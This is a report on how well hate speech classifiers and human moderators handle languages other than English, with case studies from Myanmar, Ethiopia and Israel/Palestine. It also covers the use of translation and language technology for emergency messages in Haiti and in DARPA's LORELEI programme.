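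*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, allows the same comparison for all eight languages. It used a larger sample from the same day, 30,000 random tweets per language. Its definition of hate was narrower, following Twitter's own rules and leaving out attacks on political groups, so its scores can't be compared directly with HateDay's. Of the classifiers tested, Perspective performed best in every language.

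| Language | Hateful tweets | Average precision | Times better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | 190 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | 70 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | 60 |
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | 50 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | 50 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | 30 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |

Perspective's average precision is nearly three times as high for French as for English, but hate is also three times as common in the French tweets, so relative to chance the two are about equal. Indonesian is no worse than English by that measure. Perspective clearly failed on Turkish, which it doesn't officially support, scoring only slightly better than chance. The samples contain between 32 and 181 hateful tweets per language, so the smaller differences in the last column don't mean much.

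Unreliable labels don't explain the ranking. Turkish has the lowest score, although its annotators agreed with each other the most in the follow-up, and Spanish has one of the highest, although its annotators agreed the least.

Adjusting for prevalence is the right way to compare how well models handle different languages. But the unadjusted score better reflects what moderators see, because when hate speech is rare in a language, more of the flagged posts are false alarms, even if the model handles that language as well as any other.

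### Whom the hate is aimed at

Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low English score to researchers studying the wrong targets of hate. Politics was among the most common targets in English and accounted for up to 66% of the hate in German, but academic datasets contain relatively little political hate. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was over-represented among the tweets the best model missed.

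Detection scores were higher for samples where the mix of targets in the academic datasets was closer to the mix in the real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76. In India, for example, religion accounts for 41% of the hate, mostly directed at Muslims, and four of the five academic datasets found for India cover religion.

English had 590,142 labelled examples and French had 18,071, but the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with detection scores, and the trend was negative. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument about English dominance, that more research on a language gives its speakers better tools.

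A correlation across only 12 samples is weak evidence. This one also uses the academic datasets as a proxy for the models' training data, but the best model in 10 of the 12 samples was Perspective, a commercial product whose training data may be quite different.

The follow-up gives the explanation some independent support. With political hate excluded, the best English score rose from 25 to about 60 times better than chance, and the best German score rose from 19 to about 50 times. If political hate were as easy to detect as other hate, excluding it should have barely changed these ratios.

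### Rude posts that aren't hateful

Offensive tweets were much more common than hateful ones, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese. Both kinds contain swear words and insults, so classifiers give offensive tweets high scores too. On average, offensive tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful ones among the very highest-scoring tweets.

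This is part of why scores were so high for French. A classifier has fewer rude but permitted French tweets to mistake for hate speech.

Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful statements or would have been hateful with slightly different wording. Some were replies that might well have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

### Automatic removal and human review

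On HateDay, no threshold gave the best model both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country. A platform that automatically deleted every tweet the model flagged would therefore either miss at least half of the hateful tweets or delete at least as many permitted tweets as hateful ones. The highest F1 score was 0.47, for India.

Large platforms more often have people check the flagged posts. The share of all posts they have to read is:

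share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

Tonneau and colleagues calculated that people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. In English, that would be 5.1 million tweets a day. If 0.4% of tweets were hateful, about one in 31 of the tweets reviewed would be hateful. Reviewing 10% of tweets would catch 70% to 90% of hateful tweets in most places, but only 40% in Turkish. Reviewing 1% would catch 20% to 40% in most places.

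Reviewers can do more good by starting with popular tweets. In the follow-up, 67% of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in the first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of that engagement in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, compared with 16.6% for reviewing 80% of hateful tweets. Both estimates assume that three people check each tweet. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction, though most of this difference is probably because Arabic has nine times as many tweets.

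All these estimates use publicly available classifiers. Platforms also have private classifiers, users' histories, and reports from other users, so they can probably do better. The estimates cover only text from one platform on one day.

### Tests of newer models

HateDay's models date from 2024 or earlier, and its two general-purpose language models were small even then. The follow-up also tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, on the same day's tweets. Like the older classifiers, it achieved high recall only at very low precision. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included the instruction that hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. The annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence, so GPT-5.1 may have flagged milder tweets than they did. The models of late 2026 are also considerably stronger than GPT-5.1.

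Other recent tests use research datasets, where hate is common. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labelled posts in 14 languages. The model's F1 score was 0.96 in English, 0.91 in Arabic, 0.90 in Turkish, German and Spanish, and 0.75 in Korean and Chinese. Turkish and Arabic no longer trail European languages other than English as a group, so an open model can apparently learn to recognise hate in them if it has suitable training data. But about half the posts in most of the test sets were hateful. The imaginary classifier described earlier would also score 0.90 on such a test, even though its precision on real English tweets would be 3.5%.

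Bokaei and colleagues also found that English isn't always the best language to train on. A model trained on Urdu posts did as well in Hindi as one trained on Hindi posts, with an F1 score of 0.85. Models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better in Persian than the model trained on Persian. Training one model on all 14 languages raised the English score by 2 points but lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 16. With training on groups of languages that transferred well to each other, no language scored lower than it had with its own model. The main patterns also appeared with two versions of Google's Gemma, including Gemma 4.

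Urdu has 246 million speakers, but *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) found no papers devoted to it among the 205 from the main research workshop on online abuse. In the same study, five models labelled Urdu posts, translated them into English and labelled the translations. The label changed for 16% to 18% of posts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and for 27% and 32% with two small open models. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts as normal in Urdu but flagged them in English.

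A changed label doesn't show which version the model got right, and a clumsy translation can make a post sound ruder. Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test on 125 posts with Google Translate and found similar rates of disagreement for the three larger models. A weaker translation system produced much more disagreement, so translation causes some of it.

Ng and colleagues found that, among four Southeast Asian languages, models were least accurate in Tagalog, and that they had the most trouble with slang. In *Harm or Humor* (2026), a test of harmful jokes that includes images and video, every model scored higher in English than in Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in both, with 85.2% in English and 78.4% in Arabic. The result suggests that strong models still have trouble with implied meaning in Arabic, although harmful humour isn't the same as hate speech.

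### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective, the best detector in most of HateDay's samples. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day and offers users no direct help in moving to another one. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February.

Researchers will then be unable to run Perspective on new posts, and small publishers that rely on it will need a replacement. The open classifiers in HateDay were a poor substitute in the languages where Perspective did best. The best open classifier scored 16.0% in French, compared with Perspective's 37.7%, and 11.6% in Spanish, compared with 34.1%. Newer language models may be able to replace Perspective, but anyone choosing one should test it on a random sample of the posts they plan to classify, so that hate is as rare in the test as it will be in use.

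## How platforms moderate languages other than English

Platforms combine detection software with reports from users and decisions by paid moderators, and any of the three can fail in a particular language. According to its report on April to September 2024, X uses machine learning models and simpler rules, such as keyword lists, to look for posts that break its policies. X may let a model act by itself if it has been accurate enough in the past. Moderators decide on the other flagged posts and on those that users report, and users can appeal.

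Suppose someone posts a threat in Amharic and includes the victim's address. A classifier with little Amharic in its training data may score the threat as harmless. The victim can report it, but only after finding the right form and understanding the categories on it. That can be hard in any language, and Meta has to simplify the process on Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). A moderator who can't read Amharic then has to rely on a machine translation, and whoever handles the appeal may have to as well.

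Translation is a poor substitute for a moderator who knows the language. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which English speakers who read translations of Mandarin posts judged how harmful the posts were differently from native Mandarin speakers. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) points out that harmless slang in one country may be offensive in another. Even an accurate translation can therefore lose an insult.

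These failures also reinforce each other. X trains its abuse model on violations it has already found and decides which languages to hire for based on the reports its moderators review. If nobody at X reads Amharic, X will confirm few violations in it, so the model will have few examples to learn from. And if Amharic speakers stop reporting posts because nothing happens, X will see little reason to hire anyone who reads the language.

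A lot of moderation doesn't depend on language. In its report on Facebook in the EU for January to June 2025, Meta (2025) counts about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who handle material such as nudity regardless of language. Software made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU in that period, but only 49% of removals for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. So people still made most of the decisions about threats, which depend heavily on wording.

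### Posts wrongly left up and posts wrongly removed

A platform can leave up a post that breaks its rules or remove one that doesn't. Lowering the score at which software removes a post reduces the first error and increases the second. Both errors can be common in the same language if the classifier is inaccurate enough. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes this problem in languages of the Global South, where platforms leave up harmful posts and delete harmless ones.

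Meta's figures give some idea of how often it wrongly removes posts and how often it wrongly leaves them up. Facebook users in the EU appealed against about 2.25 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored about 786,000 posts, or 35%. People also appealed 1.94 million times after Facebook rejected their reports, and Facebook then removed the content in about 190,000 cases, or 10%. These aren't error rates for all posts, because most people never appeal and Meta is judging its own decisions.

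Outside bodies also find mistakes in both directions. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found more than 1,700 platform decisions wrong. In their follow-up to HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues checked whether the hateful tweets in their one-day sample were still online five months later. About 80% were, and Twitter had been no more likely to remove them than non-hateful tweets. The sample includes English tweets, so English speakers weren't getting good moderation either.

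### Moderators compared with the number of posts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to disclose how many moderators they have and which languages those moderators know. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), Tonneau and colleagues averaged the counts that six companies disclosed from mid-2023 to late 2024. If a company didn't list an EU language, they counted zero moderators for it.

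A headcount means little without knowing how much people post. For X, Tonneau and colleagues used the same day of tweets as in HateDay. For YouTube, they used a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and they corrected its results using labels from native speakers. They could then compare each language with English:

relative allocation = (moderators ÷ posts in the language) / (moderators ÷ posts in English)

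X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Portuguese had 9% of that rate, and Arabic and Spanish each had 7%, or about two moderators per million daily posts. Only German and Bulgarian had higher rates than English. Italian had about as many moderators in total as Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian.

A language with less abuse might need fewer moderators. The follow-up to HateDay measured how common hateful tweets were in each language, so we can roughly adjust for this.

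| Language on X | Moderators per post, compared with English | Frequency of hate, compared with English | Moderators per hateful post, compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 9% | 0.6 times | 16% |
| Arabic | 7% | 1.3 times | 5% |
| Spanish | 7% | 1.7 times | 4% |

Portuguese looks a little better after the adjustment and the other two look worse. The last column is approximate because the samples contained few hateful tweets, but no plausible correction would bring these languages close to English.

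About 16 million EU users of X, or 14% of the total, lived in countries where X had no moderator for the national language. The equivalent figures were 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. X's moderators could still read some of what these users wrote, because the languages without moderators made up only 31% of tweets in the affected countries on average.

YouTube, the main exception, had more moderators per video for most EU languages than for English. It had fewer for Spanish and Portuguese, which suggests that it was spending less on its Latin American audience. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube, compared with 7.5% on X. So a platform can serve smaller European languages better than English if it chooses to, and the shortage on X isn't an inevitable result of running a service in many languages.

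The calculation has some weaknesses. It compares tweets from September 2022 with moderator counts from 2023 and 2024, after X had changed owners and lost many users and staff. It also uses English as the baseline, but The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports the researchers' warning that nobody knows whether 27 moderators per million posts is enough. Because most companies disclosed counts only for EU languages, there are no comparable figures for Hausa or Amharic.

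### Newer counts

X has cut its moderation staff by more than half. Its first DSA report listed 2,294 moderation staff worldwide, according to DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). X listed 1,275 in 2024, and Social Media Today reports 1,059 for July to December 2025.

The 2024 report shows thin coverage of languages other than English. English was the main language of 1,117 of the 1,275 moderators. One moderator had Italian as a main language, for 8.2 million users in Italy, and another spoke Polish as a second language, for 9.1 million users in Poland. The report no longer listed the single Dutch speaker from 2023, although the Netherlands had 8.4 million users.

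Meta employs many more reviewers. The table below combines its reviewer counts for the first half of 2025 with its figures for Facebook users. The last column gives the share of automatic removals that Facebook later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users (millions) | Reviewers per million users | Automatic removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 | 24 | 6.8% |
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 | 21 | 9.8% |
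| German | 635 | 37.1 | 17 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 | 9 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 | 6 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 | 5 | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 10.2% |

The user numbers are for the main country where people speak each language (Germany plus Austria for German), and the reviewers also cover Instagram. Even allowing for that, Croatian had about four times as many reviewers per user as Polish, so smaller languages don't consistently have lower ratios.

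Facebook reversed 10.7% of automatic removals in English, a lower share than in 11 of the other EU languages and a higher share than in 12. The reversal rate depends on who appeals and who reads the appeal, so it isn't a reliable measure of how well the software handles each language. Irish had no reviewers and a reversal rate of only 6.3%, while Maltese had one reviewer and the highest rate, 24.7%. A low rate might mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that nobody catches them.

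The European Commission's standard format for platforms' transparency reports has applied since July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using it in early 2026. Platforms now have to report the accuracy of automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight of the reports in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and a figure for Germany doesn't separate posts in Turkish from the rest.

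Staffing is hard to compare in the new reports. YouTube lists 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do, and X reports slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Some of the accuracy figures are also puzzling. YouTube reports that its automated systems have a recall of 0.9996 on advertisements but 0.0015 on users' content, which would mean they find almost none of the violations there. Facebook's reported recall of 0.52 is more believable.

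### Myanmar, 2017

Facebook's moderation in Myanmar failed at several stages. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) concluded that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hatred in a country where most users treated it as the internet. It also found that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively.

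The mission itself reported a Facebook post four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly helping the mission, and commenters wanted him killed. Facebook replied to each report that the post didn't break its rules. It took the post down several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact. Months afterwards, the mission still found at least 16 copies.

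In early 2015, only two people who spoke Burmese were reviewing posts for Facebook, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation. Reuters also found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar.

Burmese was also harder to moderate because most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that assigns many Burmese characters different code numbers from Unicode, the standard that most software expects. The same sentence could therefore reach a classifier in two incompatible forms. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Facebook hired to examine its role in Myanmar, recommended in *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that the company help the country move to Unicode.

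Facebook accepted that it had not done enough in Myanmar. By November 2018 it had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers, and it reported that its systems had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there, up from 13% a year earlier. This was a real change, but the percentage leaves out hate speech that neither users nor software found.

Better language technology would have helped in Myanmar, but it would not have been enough. The UN fact-finding mission reported a post through Facebook's user reporting system, so Facebook did not need a classifier to find it. Some of the worst material also came from people Facebook could have identified by name. In August 2018 it banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the head of the army, and removed pages and accounts that had almost 12 million followers. The mission did not claim to know how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and asked for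 an independent investigation of that question.

### Ethiopia, 2020 and 2021

When war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, Facebook already had its experience in Myanmar to learn from. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 show that the company rated Ethiopia among the countries most at risk. But according to Reuters (2021), one of the documents showed that in 2020 Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. Haugen told the British Parliament that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six main languages.

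An internal Facebook report from March 2021, which CNN obtained, warned that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities. So the company's investigators had found some of the dangerous accounts without a good classifier, but according to the report, the company's countermeasures weren't sufficient.

In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. People had named and accused him in Facebook posts. His son says that he reported the posts and that Facebook didn't act in time. He is suing Meta in Kenya, where a court ruled in 2025 that it could hear the case. The court has not decided whether the posts led to the killing.

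Facebook replied to the 2021 disclosures that it had added staff and could now review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It also reported acting on 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, 98% of which it had found before anyone reported them. In June 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements in Amharic that contained extreme hate speech. Facebook approved all 12, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. Advertisements go through a separate check, and 12 is a small number, but the result shows that Facebook can miss extreme hate speech in Amharic. The 98% figure doesn't measure such misses because it covers only content the company acted on.

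Missing language technology was a larger part of the moderation problem in Ethiopia than in Myanmar, and it was easier to foresee. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* argues that low profits lead companies to put too few moderators and too little software into African markets they consider marginal.

### Arabic and Hebrew, May 2021

In May 2021, during protests in East Jerusalem and eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. Meta commissioned BSR to investigate. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content, relative to the number of users, and too little Hebrew content.

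Meta removed more legitimate posts in Arabic than in Hebrew. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate. The Arabic posts then didn't always reach a moderator who knew the dialect. In one case, a contractor's employee added the name of the al-Aqsa mosque to a list of blocked hashtags after taking it from a US government list that included the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades.

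*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) reports, based on documents from the Haugen disclosures, that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, a precision of 23%, because deleting 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on Facebook.

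BSR attributed part of the imbalance to policy rather than language. US law restricts what Meta can host from organisations the government has designated as terrorist, and Palestinians are more likely than Israelis to mention such organisations because Hamas governs Gaza. BSR found no intentional bias, but it found the effect on Palestinians discriminatory. Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four others, and it built a Hebrew classifier.

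In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not applying its Hebrew classifier to Instagram comments because it had too little data. Meta had also lowered the certainty its software needed before hiding a hostile comment from 80% to 25%, but only for comments from the Palestinian territories.

### Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

Headcounts for "Arabic" or "Tamil" can hide differences within each language that matter a great deal to a moderator. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) brings together four studies by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed users, language activists, company representatives and others about moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua.

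Each of these languages varies from place to place. Moroccan and Iraqi Arabic differ so much that speakers can struggle to understand each other. Kiswahili slang differs between Kenya and Tanzania, Tamil speakers in India and Sri Lanka live in different political contexts, and some varieties of Quechua are about as distinct as separate languages. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, found that companies gave moderators in North Africa posts from across the Arab world, including posts in dialects they didn't know well. BSR had already found a similar mismatch with Palestinian posts. A DSA report would count all of these moderators simply as Arabic speakers.

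Elswah blames poor training data as well as ignorance of local culture. *Think Outside the Data* draws on interviews with 22 specialists in detecting harmful content in the same four languages. It adds that standard ways of preparing text for a classifier were designed for English and suit these languages badly. The specialists also complained that platforms restrict access to posts, which keeps outside researchers from building better datasets.

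This evidence comes mostly from interviews, so it shows how moderation goes wrong better than it shows how often. The interviews also make clear that companies could cheaply improve moderation by sending each post to a moderator from the right country when they already employ one.

### More automation since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would use software to search only for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and would wait for users to report milder ones. This should reduce wrongful removals in languages the software handles badly. But it also makes moderation depend more on user reports, so more abuse may stay up in languages that have no moderators.

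Social Media Today reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU in the second half of 2025 without human review, and that 97.6% of these decisions were correct. Trujillo and colleagues list 0.938 as TikTok's recall. The match suggests that TikTok calculates recall as the share of known violations that its software acted on. If so, a threat in Maltese that neither the software nor a person noticed wouldn't lower the figure.

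In the first half of 2024, TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU, including six for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024). In July 2026, it announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that most of the cuts would fall on the safety department, which also covers the Middle East and Latin America. The employees' union says the people at risk include specialists in particular languages and countries.

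Replacing moderators with software could improve moderation in some languages. The strongest models of late 2026 understand far more Amharic or Maltese than a moderator who reads neither, so a platform with no moderators who speak a language could improve its service by using such a model. The risk is greater where software replaces someone who knows the local slang and politics, especially if the company chooses a cheaper model. To tell whether moderation has improved or worsened, people outside the company would need to know how many harmful posts the system misses in each language, based on a random sample, and how many harmless ones it removes. Under the DSA's new format, platforms are asked to report accuracy, precision and recall by language, but they can still calculate recall only on violations they have already found.

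## Finding requests for help in many languages

Unlike platforms, relief workers have to get hold of people's messages before they can read them. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, most foreign responders couldn't read the messages, which were in Haitian Kreyòl, so volunteers translated them by hand. The US government later paid researchers to find out whether software could translate such messages from any language at a day's notice.

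### Mission 4636

The earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010 killed an estimated 200,000 people and displaced 2.3 million. The country's emergency phone line stopped working, but phone companies soon restored most of their towers, so people could send texts. In 48 hours, a small group of aid workers and programmers set up Mission 4636, a service that let anyone in Haiti text the number 4636 for free, and radio stations publicized it.

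Robert Munro, who later counted the languages in ACL abstracts, coordinated the online volunteers. In one text quoted in *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (Munro, 2010), a family in Carrefour gave its street address and asked for food and water. Another text reported a woman giving birth in Delmas 31. Volunteers saw one message at a time on a web page, translated it into English, chose a category and marked the place on a map. The system then sent the result to responders in Haiti, chiefly the US military.

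A text message doesn't include its sender's location, so the volunteers had to work it out from the wording. They asked each other for help in an online chat. One asked what "akwatab" meant, and others worked out that it was a water purification tablet. Another was looking for Thomassin, which had no street names on the online map, and a colleague who knew the area well supplied the coordinates.

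About 2,000 people from at least 49 countries volunteered, most of them members of the Haitian diaspora. Paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over. Together, the two groups processed more than 40,000 messages in the first six weeks and about 80,000 in all, of which some 45,000 became reports for responders. Munro at first put the median time from a text's arrival to its delivery in English at under ten minutes. The organisers later analysed the records and put it at under five.

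The service could handle about 10,000 messages a day, or one for every 1,000 people in Haiti. The organisers worried that a single rumour on the radio could swamp it, and they turned down an offer to advertise the number on every phone on the main network.

Sorting the messages was harder than it looks, even for people who spoke the language. When different volunteers got the same message, they nearly always agreed on whether it was an emergency. But many misunderstood the category "food distribution", which was meant for messages saying that an agency was handing out food, and used it for requests for food. A classifier trained on those labels would have learned to confuse the two.

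### A translation system in under five days

No ready-made software could translate Kreyòl when the earthquake struck. Lewis (2010), in *Haitian Creole*, describes how a Microsoft team built a system after a colleague involved in the relief effort emailed them on 19 January. Nobody on the team knew Kreyòl, and they had no text in it. They released a first version about four and a half days later.

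The team started with sentences that Carnegie Mellon University had collected for an abandoned speech translation project in the 1990s. They added the Bible, the Haitian constitution, government documents and, later, texts from Mission 4636 with the volunteers' translations. They also found a linguist fluent in Kreyòl, and native speakers who corrected the output.

Translation systems of that period learned by counting which English phrases appeared opposite which Kreyòl phrases in translated text. With so little text, spelling differences mattered a lot. The word *mwen* ("I", "me" or "my") can also appear as *m'*, *'m* or plain *m*, either attached to the next word or separate. If writers use all four spellings equally, each appears only a quarter as often as a single spelling would. Phones made this worse by dropping accents or turning accented letters into question marks. The team therefore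 converted short forms to full ones in both the training text and the text to be translated.

Lewis reports BLEU scores for a version from some months later. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a machine translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scored 29.89 from Kreyòl into English and 18.30 in the other direction. Only 36 of the 586 test sentences came from text messages, so the scores are a poor guide to how well it would have translated texts to 4636.

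Relief workers used the system, but it did not replace the volunteers. When Lewis was writing, his team and the organisers were still discussing whether to have the machine produce first drafts. People wrote the translations that reached responders within minutes in January and February 2010.

### The dispute over how much it helped

Munro writes that, according to the responders, the service saved hundreds of lives and directed the first food and aid to tens of thousands of people. Vator (2010), a technology news site, quotes Craig Clark of the US Marine Corps as saying that there were hundreds of such success stories, although he had no time to document them. A report for the United States Institute of Peace (2010), written by people who had worked on the map, also says that responders soon began using the mapped messages to decide where to send help.

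That map was a separate project. Students in Boston took about 3,000 of the translated messages and published them using Ushahidi, crisis-mapping software first developed in Kenya. The map became famous, and many later accounts treated it as the whole effort.

Paul Currion, a consultant on information systems for aid agencies, studied the messages on the map and called this kind of data "operationally useless" in a large disaster. Slee (2010) quotes his argument at length in *Macrowikinomics 2*. Currion accepted that the messages had helped search and rescue teams, who need to know about one person in one place. But he argued that most relief work is more like supplying clean water to a million people, and an agency can't work out how to do that from a few thousand individual requests. Slee also quotes the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who thought that the response teams were already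 overwhelmed and that more messages only added to their unread mail.

Munro replied in a blog post, *Duty calls* (2010), that Currion had looked at a small part of the data, had not seen which messages the responders marked as needing action, and had not asked the responders what they did with them. The responders had chosen to act on individual requests for water and on clusters of requests for food. Within two weeks of the earthquake, they told the organisers that they could handle more messages than they were getting.

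Toyama and Munro may both be right, but about different weeks. At the start of the second week, the organisers nearly closed the service because they couldn't get relief organisations to use it. About two days later they learned that the US Coast Guard was using the messages and wanted more.

Munro's account of what the responders did is more convincing than Currion's, because Currion was judging the service by the public map. The number of lives saved is less certain, since it rests on what responders told the organisers and nobody has published a list of cases. In *Duty calls*, Munro claims direct knowledge of only "dozens". During the first three days, the two people passing reports to rescue teams by hand knew of one successful rescue.

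Some famous stories are also wrong. The business book Slee reviewed opens with a young girl's rescue and credits the online map for it, but the students didn't start adding texts from 4636 until two days after the message in the story.

The organisers came to think that the service had done little for people trapped in rubble but much more for places that aid hadn't reached. People in one district on the far side of the capital sent three texts to report that no aid had arrived. The World Food Programme then delivered aid and found about 2,500 people there.

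For *Social Media and SMS in the Haiti Earthquake*, Dugdale, Van de Walle and Koeppinghoff interviewed people who managed information during the response. One estimated that up to 90% of the reports of people trapped at a particular address were wrong, but thought the reports were about 80% right at the level of an area, because the areas with the most reports had the most collapsed houses. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that even a perfectly translated request could send a team to the wrong building.

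For the *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011) planned fieldwork in Boston and Haiti to measure the map's effect. They ran short of time and money and never went to Haiti, so they couldn't ask the people who had sent the messages whether anyone had come to help.

### LORELEI, or a new language in a day

Haiti had a large diaspora with internet connections and time to help, but the people hit by the next disaster might not. No one can build tools in advance for every language that might suddenly be needed. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a programme called Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents (LORELEI) to work on this problem. *Advances in Low-Resource and Endangered Languages* (Tzoukermann, Christianson and colleagues, 2021) gives the Haitian earthquake as an example of the emergencies the programme was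 meant for.

LORELEI gave research teams three tasks: translating text into English, finding the names of people, places and organisations and linking them to a database, and detecting "situation frames". A situation frame is a short record of one problem in one place. It lists the type of problem, the location and whether the need is urgent. There are 11 types, including medical need, shelter and infrastructure. *A system for the 2019 Sentiment, Emotion and Cognitive State Task* (Martinez, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Spanish sentence reporting 79 dead and 868 wounded in Nicaragua. Its frame has the type "medical need", the location "Nicaragua" and the status "current" and "non-urgent". With enough frames, software can map what each place needs.

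The organisers kept the test languages secret until each evaluation began. Teams then had to submit results after one day and after one week. The first two evaluations had a further deadline after a month. The languages were Uyghur in 2016, Tigrinya and Oromo in 2017, Kinyarwanda and Sinhala in 2018, and Odia and Ilocano in 2019.

Tracey and Strassel (2020), in *Basic Language Resources for 31 Languages (Plus English)*, list what the teams received on the first day:

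- at least 1.3 million words of text in the language
- about 300,000 words of existing translations, much of it religious (the Tigrinya and Oromo collections fell short of this)
- directions to a bilingual dictionary and to other aids, such as grammars and lists of place names
- no labelled examples of any of the tasks

The teams also got some hours with a native speaker, to use as they liked. According to Tzoukermann and colleagues, the hours seemed to help most when the speaker labelled examples for the task. For everything else, the teams had to rely on transfer from other languages. They had material in 24 other languages to prepare with, and the organisers made sure that each surprise language was related to at least one of these, as Ilocano is to Tagalog.

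In practice, "any language" meant any language with over a million words of text online, a dictionary and a better-documented relative. Tracey and Strassel also say that the organisers ruled out languages that most speakers don't regularly read and write. This was practical because the tests needed text, but it left out many of the people who would be hardest to reach in a disaster.

### What LORELEI achieved

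According to Tzoukermann and colleagues, the systems in the 2019 evaluation found names in Odia and Ilocano almost as well as in English and detected situation frames 85% as well, even though the teams had found out which languages to work on at most a week earlier.

It's hard to tell how useful the systems were, because the 85% is relative to their English score, which Tzoukermann and colleagues don't give. An F1 of 0.60 in English would mean 0.51 in the other two languages, and 0.40 would mean 0.34. The human annotators also disagreed a good deal about the right frames, which limits how high any system could score. Several authors worked for DARPA, its contractors or the Defense Department, so this isn't an outside assessment.

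The programme also tried its software in three disaster exercises in the Balkans. In the 2019 exercise, in Montenegro, participants wrote 811 pretend social media messages in Montenegrin, of which 332 described a need and 479 were irrelevant. LORELEI's software turned the messages into alerts, and the organisers sent out fire engines or rescue teams in response.

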